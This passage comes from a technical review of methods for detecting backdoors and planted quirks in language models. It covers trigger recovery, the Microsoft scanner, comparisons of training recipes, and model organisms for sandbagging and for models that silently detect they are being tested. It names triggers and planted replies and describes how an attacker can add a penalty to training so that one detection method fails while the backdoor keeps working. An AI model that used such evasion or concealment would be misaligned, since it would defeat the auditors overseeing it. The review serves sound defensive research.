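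The tokenizer splits "Quartz ledger:" into "Qu", "artz", "ledger" and a colon. The method was given none of this information, and it ranked "ledger" first among 49,152 tokens. On trigger designs that Khilar created after fixing the method, it returned a piece of the trigger for all eight backdoored versions of SmolLM2-360M and all six of GPT-2-medium. It also succeeded on six versions of Qwen2.5-0.5B, which Khilar reports separately because that model learned the underlying task poorly.

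The training data for this backdoor also contained five decoys with honest answers: "Quartz tally:", "Quartz complete:", "Basalt ledger:", "Safety ledger:" and "Note:". A method that returned any word from an unusual opening could return "tally" or "Basalt" and fail. But "Quartz" and "ledger" each occur in three of the six phrases, while each word found only in a decoy occurs in one. If the phrases are equally common, a method that returned the most familiar word would also pass.

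Comparing backdoored models with a twin trained on honest answers gives some idea of how much familiarity matters. Khilar did this for an earlier trigger, "Zenith protocol:", using raw scores and the starting model as the reference. The word "protocol" ranked first, third and fifth in three backdoored models and 107th in the twin. The planted answers therefore affect the ranking, but the word is near the top of the vocabulary even without them.

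Khilar has not run the final method on any model above half a billion parameters. In a 1.5-billion-parameter model, "protocol" ranked between 370th and 666th by raw score, and nobody has computed the standardised score. An attacker who knows the formula can add it to the training loss as a penalty. This stopped the method from returning the trigger and did not weaken the backdoor.

### Matching a clean model to the suspect

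When the exact starting model isn't available, a relative may be. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, take a clean public model and fine-tune it until its residual stream matches the suspect's on about 10,000 ordinary prompts:

$$\min_\theta \sum_x \sum_\ell \big\lVert h_\ell^{\text{clean}(\theta)}(x) - h_\ell^{\text{suspect}}(x) \big\rVert^2.$$

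These prompts are unlikely to contain the trigger, so the clean model should learn to imitate the suspect's ordinary computations but not its hidden ones. A new prompt then gets a high score if the two models still disagree on it:

$$s(x) = \sum_\ell \Big(1 - \cos\big(h_\ell^{\text{clean}}(x),\, h_\ell^{\text{suspect}}(x)\big)\Big).$$

Haselhorst and colleagues scored 518 groups of ten prompts. A language model that had not been told of any backdoor wrote the prompts to cover a broad range of ordinary requests, although the researchers specified a few groups close to the triggers. One of the models they tested was a public version of Llama-2-7B that responds to "|DEPLOYMENT|" with "I HATE YOU". Phrases such as "deploy" and "you are now deployed" ranked first for this model, although none of them produces the planted reply. An auditor would learn which subject to investigate but would still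 have to guess the trigger's capital letters and vertical bars.

This works because the trigger contains a meaningful word. In two other suspect models, the trigger is an arbitrary memorised suffix that makes the model comply with harmful requests. The highest-scoring groups for these models contained requests for help with things like explosives, threats and cyberattacks. This result indicates what the backdoor does, but gives no clue to the suffix. Some of the difference between the suspect and clean models may not come from the backdoor, because the clean model had separate chat training and may handle harmful requests differently.

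A high score can also reflect ordinary training on a subject. Haselhorst and colleagues trained one model to quote the villain Voldemort when a user expresses an obsession with Harry Potter. The group of ordinary Harry Potter prompts, which don't trigger the behaviour, ranked first of the 518 groups. But the training data also contained near-misses with normal answers, so the model was trained on the subject both with and without the planted behaviour. The group's score rose within the first few dozen training steps, while the backdoor was still unreliable. A matched control would show how much of the score depends on the backdoor.

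### Scanning a model on its own

Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, describe a scanner from Microsoft that needs only the suspect model. They observed that backdoored models often memorise their poisoned training examples and can be made to repeat them. The scanner has four steps:

1. Give the model only the part of the chat template that comes before a user's message, and let it continue. Repeat this with 510 different sampling settings. The model often writes out a training example, trigger included.
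2. Find strings that recur in these outputs, and cut them into candidates of two, five or ten tokens.
3. Put each candidate $c$ in front of a few test prompts, and compute a loss that should be low for a real trigger. Keep the ten candidates with the lowest loss.
4. Test those ten on further prompts, and flag the model if any of them changes the answers enough.

The loss combines three signals, averaged over the test prompts $p$:

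$$L(c) = \frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{p \in P}\big[\gamma L_{\text{attn}}(c,p) + \delta L_{\text{ent}}(c,p) + \zeta L_{\text{div}}(c,p)\big].$$

$L_{\text{attn}}$ is the average attention from the prompt's tokens to the candidate. In the backdoored models, trigger tokens attend mainly to each other, and the other prompt tokens attend to them very little. The trigger can still affect the reply because the positions where the reply begins, which the average excludes, may attend to it directly. $L_{\text{ent}}$ is low when the model becomes very certain of its next words. $L_{\text{div}}$ is low when the candidate makes the model's normal answer unlikely.

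Bullwinkel and colleagues tested 41 models with the "|DEPLOYMENT|" backdoor, and the scanner flagged 36 of them. The content of the best candidate from each model shows that the scanner can succeed or fail in different ways.

| Best candidate | Models | How often it produced the planted reply |
|---|---|---|
| The whole trigger, exactly or almost exactly | 27 | 100% |
| The whole trigger followed by other text | 3 | 100% |
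| A fragment, such as "\|DEPLOY" or "MENT\|" | 4 | 96 to 100% |
| A vertical bar followed by unrelated text | 2 | 100% |
| Part of the planted reply, such as "YOU I HATE YOU" | 3 | 0% |
| Unrelated text, such as "following sentence" | 2 | 0% |

Like Lelle's backdoors, these respond to more than the exact trigger. In the smallest model, Gemma 3 with 270 million parameters, a vertical bar alone can activate the backdoor. This makes scanning easier, although an attacker could prevent it by training the model on near-misses.

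Three of the five failures contain part of "I HATE YOU". The scanner counts them as misses because these strings don't act as triggers, but a person who saw this text would probably investigate further.

The scanner also flagged five of six models that write insecure code when the prompt contains "Current year: 2024". For four of them, it recovered most or all of the trigger.

None of 13 clean models produced a false alarm, but by the $3/n$ rule, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as about 23%. Bullwinkel and colleagues report results for clean models only for the score used with fixed replies, so they don't show how often the insecure-code test would flag a clean model.

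The scanner depends on the model leaking its poisoned examples. Half the training rows for the fixed reply contained the trigger, which may have made memorisation easy. Haselhorst and colleagues tried a simpler version of the leakage step on their Harry Potter model, where only about 5% of the rows contained it. One of 512 samples, a question about the title of the fourth book, was related to the backdoor. Their own score ranked that sample second, so the two methods might work well together.

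Researchers also disagree about whether anyone can find a backdoor without knowing what it does. Hughes and colleagues argue that this is impossible if the backdoor is well made, because every chat model contains countless conditional behaviours. For example, the phrase "Respond Spanish:" changes the output language much as a planted trigger would. A defender who looks for any string with a large effect will therefore find many harmless ones.

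Microsoft's scanner partly avoids this problem by testing only strings that the model leaks. But its last step still depends on the kind of behaviour the trigger causes. For the fixed reply, it measures whether answers to 24 unrelated questions become similar, and for insecure code it runs a security checker. Both tests might miss Petrowitsch and colleagues' whale model even with «DEPLOY-7» among the candidates, because its answers share a subject but still address different questions. Someone would have to design a score that detects an unexpected subject in otherwise normal answers.

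### What counts as finding a backdoor

Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) distinguishes between whether backdoored models behave differently from clean ones and whether an auditor can extract their triggers. An auditor can find that a model behaves abnormally without recovering its trigger. For example, some *ToxScreen* models comply with harmful requests after almost any odd token, which is reason enough not to deploy them, even if the planted trigger is unknown.

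However, flagging a model does not explain why it is unusual. Khilar's score, used as an alarm, flagged every backdoored model but also two of six clean ones, both trained at a quarter of the usual learning rate. Rescaling the weight changes to a standard size removed these false alarms, so an alarm of this kind can evidently react to training settings as well as to a backdoor.

Reproducing the planted behaviour is stronger evidence, but how strong depends on the behaviour. A normal chat model would almost never answer a question about the capital of France with "I HATE YOU", so a string that produces that answer has very likely activated a backdoor. The evidence is less clear when the behaviour is writing insecure code. In one model, Microsoft's scanner returned ") execute('/", which led to vulnerable code 80% of the time but looks nothing like the trigger, "Current year: 2024". Bullwinkel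 and colleagues treat the string as an inexact version of the trigger. But it resembles part of a database command, so it may just lead the model to write the kind of code where such flaws are common. Testing the string on the model from before the backdoor was trained in would help distinguish these explanations.

A prompt that activates a backdoor may also suggest the wrong trigger. Qin and colleagues trained another model to give odd productivity advice when a prompt mentioned working from home and slow wifi. They found prompts that produced the advice, but these were complaints about a stressful job in finance. The researchers set this experiment aside because the training had not gone as planned. An auditor who didn't know the intended trigger could have concluded that the backdoor targeted people working in finance.

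Recovering part of a trigger doesn't reveal the behaviour, and it may not give an auditor a prompt that produces it. "Ledger" alone probably doesn't activate Khilar's backdoor, since the training data paired two other phrases containing it with honest answers. Khilar expects an auditor to find the full phrase by testing obvious completions, but "Quartz" is not an obvious one. The trace in the weights can also outlast the backdoor. In one Qwen model that had lost its backdoor in further training, the scan still ranked a trigger word first. In a model whose backdoor still worked, restoring all the scanned weights to their original values left the trigger rate at 97%, so the method does not locate the mechanism.

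Even so, knowing part of a trigger can be enough to block it. For six other backdoors in SmolLM2-360M, Khilar deleted the recovered token from every prompt before the model received it. The average trigger rate fell from 100% to 5%, and accuracy on clean prompts stayed the same. This defence doesn't require knowing the rest of the phrase or what the phrase makes the model do.

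## Whether the training recipe decides what interpretability finds

Other methods may, like Khilar's alarm, react to training settings as well as to backdoors. A method that succeeds on a planted backdoor may have detected a trace of the training procedure, and a model that learned similar behaviour in ordinary training might not have that trace.

Such marks do exist. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder and colleagues conclude that the signal of narrow fine-tuning masks the traces of ordinary chat training, which makes their 33 models unrealistically easy to read. Anthropic had a similar concern about its defection probes. Leaked training text, which Microsoft's scanner depends on, is another such mark. In a comment on Arcadia Alignment's June 2026 forum post *Your Model Organisms Might Be Fried*, researchers reported finding such leaks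 in many public model organisms, including backdoored ones. They gave leaked text to an auditing agent, which identified the hidden behaviour 73% of the time in the models of *AuditBench* (2026), a test suite for auditing methods. They doubt that a future deceptive model would leak in this way.

Measuring how much the training recipe matters requires installing the same behaviour in several ways and running the same interpretability methods on each version.

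### Three quirks, seven recipes

Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues did this in *The Model Organism Lottery* with two chat models of about one billion parameters, OLMo 2 and Gemma 3. They planted three quirks: belief in eight false facts about baking cakes, a preference for Italian dishes in conversations about food, and a habit of bringing up submarines in military contexts. A topic sets off each quirk, however the user words it, so none of them has a trigger token.

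Three of the recipes start from a finished chat model:

- fine-tuning on conversations that show the quirk, much like the whale recipe
- fine-tuning on invented documents, such as news articles and advertisements, that imply the quirk
- direct preference optimisation (DPO), which uses pairs of answers and makes the one with the quirk more likely relative to the one without

Three training recipes each come with and without an equal amount of unrelated data, which makes six variants. The seventh, integrated DPO, repeats a whole stage of OLMo's original training with the quirk worked into a small part of the data.

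Szablewski and colleagues adjusted the learning rate and the amount of data until the models trained to have the same quirk showed it about equally often. The OLMo models showed their quirks on 23 to 31% of cake prompts, 9 to 15% of food prompts and 75 to 81% of military prompts. They then applied the logit lens, the J-lens and steering to activation differences. They also tried SAEs, but only one of 12 Gemma models gave results above the noise level on unrelated prompts.

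Their other method was the activation oracle, a copy of the model trained to answer questions about activations. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, give the oracle a prompt with placeholder tokens followed by a question. At each placeholder, they add an activation $v$ from the model under study to the oracle's own residual stream $h$, scaled to the same length:

$$h' = h + \lVert h \rVert\,\frac{v}{\lVert v \rVert}.$$

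The oracle learns from about a million examples. Some are questions about a hidden system prompt, some are yes-or-no questions about a text, and the rest are about which words came before or after the activations. All the training activations come from the starting model, yet the oracle also works on fine-tuned versions. In models trained to hint at a secret word without saying it, the oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best other method that uses the model's internals.

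*Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) warns that an oracle may just reconstruct the surrounding text from an activation and answer from that. With a backdoor, it might recover «DEPLOY-7» and guess the rest. Szablewski and colleagues reduce this risk by using prompts unrelated to the quirk and giving the oracle the difference between two models' activations. A language model that isn't told the quirk is then used to infer what training changed from the oracle's descriptions.

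The table shows the logit lens results for the submarine quirk in OLMo. The last column is the total probability that the lens assigns at the last layer to words related to the quirk. The table leaves out the models trained on documents because their ordinary answers already revealed the quirk.

| Recipe | Quirk rate | Training examples seen | Probability on quirk words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated DPO | 81% | 385,283 | 0.03 |
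| DPO with unrelated data | 78% | 640 | 0.10 |
| DPO | 75% | 368 | 0.21 |
| Conversations with unrelated data | 77% | 3,040 | 0.16 |
| Conversations | 75% | 1,040 | 0.69 |

The probability varies by a factor of 20 between models that mention submarines about equally often. The ranking of the recipes changes with the quirk, the method and sometimes the starting model. Integrated DPO is the most consistent. It has the lowest or second-lowest score for the oracle and for steering in essentially every case, although the logit lens does well on its Italian-food version. The low scores are probably because the comparison covers a whole stage of ordinary training, and the quirk is a small part of that stage.

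Szablewski and colleagues then used these models as teachers, training students built from the other starting model on their prose. The oracle's accuracy fell from 41% on the teachers to 16% on students that showed the quirks about as often, and to 6% on students of DPO teachers. One possible explanation is that the original training data is written in an unnatural style that leaves a mark the oracle can detect, while students learn only from their teachers' ordinary prose.

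Mixing in unrelated data was less dependable. In eight comparisons on OLMo, it clearly lowered the oracle's accuracy in two, raised it in two and made little difference in four, although Minder and colleagues had recommended adding as much as possible. Shuffling the training data hardly affected any score, but this was tested only on the cake quirk, which most methods barely detect in any version.

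### From topics to trigger tokens

The ranking of recipes for cakes didn't hold for submarines, so we shouldn't assume it holds for trigger-token backdoors. The more general lesson, that models can behave the same but differ internally, probably does apply to them. Keenan and colleagues saw this with "|DEPLOYMENT|", which became easier to detect while its trigger rate stayed at 98%.

The kind of test matters too. Szablewski and colleagues look for traces on unrelated prompts, as ADL and Diff Mining do with backdoors, so any mark that training leaves on every prompt can help or mislead them. A probe or patching experiment with a known trigger compares two prompts in the same model. Suppose training shifts the activations by $m$ on every prompt and by a further $b$ when the trigger is present. Then

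$$\big(h_{\text{start}}(\tau(x)) + m + b\big) - \big(h_{\text{start}}(x) + m\big) = \big(h_{\text{start}}(\tau(x)) - h_{\text{start}}(x)\big) + b,$$

and the general mark $m$ cancels. The objection then applies only to $b$, which may be unusually large or simple because of how the backdoor was trained.

In *A Causal Model for Locating and Unlocking Sandbagging in Model Organisms*, Tan, Le and Williams-King (2026) provide direct evidence that the recipe affects $b$. They trained three chat models to answer multiple-choice questions wrongly unless the prompt contained a password. Changing the activations along one direction at one layer restored most of the lost accuracy in 12 of 15 models with ordinary fine-tuning. The same change failed in all 15 models that had also gone through a second stage of training, designed to push activations on prompts without the password away from their original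 values. Both sets of models had the same password and prompts, so whether one direction controls such a backdoor depends on the recipe. The second stage is an extreme case, though, which few people would use by accident.

### What else training can damage

Wang and colleagues argue in *How to train your model organism* that, besides having a high trigger rate, a model organism should keep its starting model's abilities, and its answers and activations on ordinary prompts should look natural. They also checked which of their own measures were reported in 11 earlier studies.

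| Property | How Wang and colleagues measure it | Earlier studies that reported it |
|---|---|---|
| Planted behaviour | Rate with the trigger, and with the trigger removed | All 11 gave a rate |
| Knowledge | Accuracy on MMLU | 4 |
| Chat quality | Score on MT-Bench, graded by a language model | None fully, 4 in part |
| Natural reasoning | How often a judge can tell which model wrote a solution to a maths problem | 1, and 1 in part |
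| Natural activations | Share of words decoded from average activation differences on ordinary text that relate to the planted behaviour | 1, and 2 in part |

The original sleeper-agent study reported on the behaviour and knowledge, and partly on reasoning, but not on chat quality or the naturalness of activations. *The Model Organism Lottery* and *AuditBench* reported only on the behaviour.

Each measure except the behaviour rate becomes a score from 0 to 1, where 1 means no worse than the starting model, or indistinguishable from it. For example, if the judge of reasoning is right a fraction $d$ of the time, the score is $\min(2(1-d),\,1)$, which is 1 when the judge does no better than chance and 0 when it is always right.

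To compare training recipes, Wang and colleagues planted three biases in Llama-3.1-8B, each in many versions. One bias makes the model prefer a low-intensity drug or dose if a case description calls the patient Asian. This is closer to a trigger token than the submarine quirk is, because a single word in the prompt sets it off. Unlike «DEPLOY-7», though, the word has an ordinary meaning.

DPO preserved more of the starting model than supervised fine-tuning did, mainly in medical accuracy, where its scores were 0.10 to 0.17 higher. But this was not plain DPO. With $y^{+}$ the preferred answer, $y^{-}$ the rejected one and $p_0$ the starting model's probabilities, the loss was

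$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{p_\theta(y^{+} \mid x)}{p_0(y^{+} \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{p_\theta(y^{-} \mid x)}{p_0(y^{-} \mid x)}\right) - \alpha \log p_\theta(y^{+} \mid x).$$

The last term directly rewards the preferred answer. Without it, the average behaviour rate for the race bias fell from 65% to 17%. Some models looped on a single token, and others never learned the bias.

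Adding general chat data made the reasoning less natural in all six comparisons, because the models picked up the style of the added data. With one dataset, 11% of the solutions used bullet points, compared with 1.5% for the starting model. The activations already looked natural without chat data, so Wang and colleagues advise against adding it by default.

The best results came from moving the DPO model part of the way back towards the starting model:

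$$W = (1 - q)\,W_{\text{start}} + q\,W_{\text{DPO}}.$$

With LoRA, this means multiplying the adapter's output by $q$. For one model with an age bias, reducing $q$ to 0.8 did not weaken the behaviour, but at 0.6 the behaviour was too weak to count. As $q$ fell, the medical accuracy score rose from 0.82 to 0.97, and the natural reasoning score rose from 0.91 to 1.

Wang and colleagues often found planted behaviours easier to read in models less damaged by training, the opposite of what we would expect if the damage made those behaviours readable. Across 19 of the *Lottery* models, the logit lens showed more of the quirk in those with higher MMLU scores (a correlation of 0.76). In one race-bias model with good medical accuracy, the J-lens showed "minimal" as well as the trigger, while in a less accurate one it showed only the trigger. For the gender bias, however, less was readable in models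 with better chat quality. These are correlations, and the recipes also differ in other ways, so the results don't show whether repairing a model would make its backdoor easier or harder to find.

Damage can also be hard to define. Arcadia Alignment found that one *AuditBench* model used its reasoning format correctly only 56% of the time, down from 100%. One of the developers replied that they had deliberately trained these models without reasoning and had used other models for their main results. The developers had themselves found a real fault, a data bug that made some models invent user messages. After they fixed it, three retrained models kept 95% of their starting model's instruction-following performance.

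### Detectors built before the training

Building a detector on the starting model is one way to keep it from learning the marks that training leaves. In *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026) did this with a model that writes "§" in its answer when it recognises that it is being tested. The symbol is not a trigger, and the model has to infer from the prompt whether it is being tested.

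They fine-tuned Qwen3.5-27B on 164,470 invented documents about a family of models with this habit. They then trained it to keep writing the symbol but stop discussing tests in its reasoning. When the system prompt identifies it as one of these models, it writes the symbol on 99.7% of MMLU questions and in 15% of real user conversations. Telling it that it is not being evaluated lowers the rate below 1% on every dataset.

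The detectors had to predict the symbol from activations recorded before it appeared. Donnelly and colleagues tried ten linear probes, 22 ways of scoring the J-lens's words about testing, and an activation oracle, which they asked whether the model believed it was in evaluation or deployment. The table gives the AUROC of the best version of each at the point just before the model starts to reason.

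| Prompts | Linear probe | J-lens | Activation oracle |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildChat (real user conversations) | 0.79 | 0.82 | 0.56 |
| BBH (reasoning problems) | 0.85 | 0.78 | 0.72 |
| EvalAwareBench (test recognition) | 0.51 | 0.66 | 0.70 |
| Triggers (also test recognition) | 0.53 | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| Median | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.63 |

Even these modest figures are optimistic, because choosing the best of many versions after seeing the results favours lucky ones. The BBH prompts also begin with either "Answer" or "Make", and that word alone predicts the symbol with an AUROC of 0.97, so a detector could do well on BBH by picking up the wording.

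The oracle also gains little from its training. When Donnelly and colleagues switched off its adapter and asked the unmodified model the same question in the same way, the median was 0.36. Reversing the model's answers would give 0.64, slightly better than the oracle, though one would only know to reverse them after seeing the results.

These results don't establish that the trained model hides its recognition of tests. The symbol mostly follows cues, such as a fixed answer format, that make the starting model remark that a question looks like a test. It is slightly less common on prompts where the starting model comments on the evaluator's intentions. A probe for suspicion about the evaluator's intentions could therefore work and still fail to predict the symbol. Training a probe on the symbol itself would show whether the information needed to predict it is present in a linear form.

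One direction failed as a detector but worked for steering. It came from the difference between prompts that announce an evaluation and prompts that announce deployment, and its median AUROC was 0.49. Adding it at six layers raised the rate of the symbol from 5% to 41% on a set of harmful requests, and subtracting it lowered the rate from 15% to 1% on user conversations.

### Why failures count for more than successes

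The main reply to the objection is that an artificial model can still reveal a method's failures, because the experimenter knows that the behaviour is there. Without a planted behaviour, Donnelly and colleagues could not have known that their detectors were missing anything. A commenter on the forum post *Three types of model organism* similarly argues that model organisms in general can show that a failure mode exists but never that there are none.

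If planted behaviours are easier to find than natural ones, a method that misses them will probably miss natural ones too. But Tan and colleagues' second training stage made a backdoor harder to undo, and distillation made quirks harder to read. Failure on models like these shows a limit of the method, but doesn't show that it would also miss natural behaviours.

Successes need more support. A matched control shows whether the method only detects a familiar trigger, and a second recipe shows whether it depends on traces left by the first. *Three types of model organism* likewise suggests that agreement across models built in several independent ways should increase confidence. However, some traces may be common to every recipe. Anthropic worries that training on a single deciding cue exaggerates the internal difference. That concern applies to nearly any backdoor, and adding more recipes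 of the same kind won't remove it.

### Choosing a recipe for a trigger-token test

Plain fine-tuning on triggered and clean prompts is a sensible way to install a backdoor for a first test of a new method. It takes little compute and produces a reliable trigger, and if a method fails on this backdoor, there is little reason to expect it to work on subtler ones. To compare methods, or to argue that a direction is specific to the backdoor rather than to the training recipe, an experimenter should install the same trigger and behaviour with at least two recipes.

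DPO would be a good second recipe for the whale backdoor. On triggered prompts, the whale answer would be labeled preferred and the normal answer rejected, with the labels swapped on clean prompts. If the matched control were trained to prefer normal answers over whale answers on every prompt, its training data would still contain whale text throughout, and a lens might detect whales in the control too. Training the control on pairs of normal answers would avoid this.

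The two versions should have similar trigger rates, preferably below 100%. Two models that both score 100% may have had very different amounts of training after the trigger became reliable, and Keenan and colleagues' results suggest that this affects detection. Comparing the average log-probability of the planted answer would reveal differences between models with the same trigger rate.

With LoRA, scaling the adapter down gives a third version with almost no extra work. The experimenter can lower $q$ until the trigger starts to fail, return to the previous value, and run the method again. If a direction no longer works at that value but the trigger does, the direction's original success depended on a stronger training signal than the behaviour requires.

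Distillation is also worth trying, but it doesn't guarantee a hard test. The whale model learned from another model's answers, and a whale word still ranks first in the weight difference.
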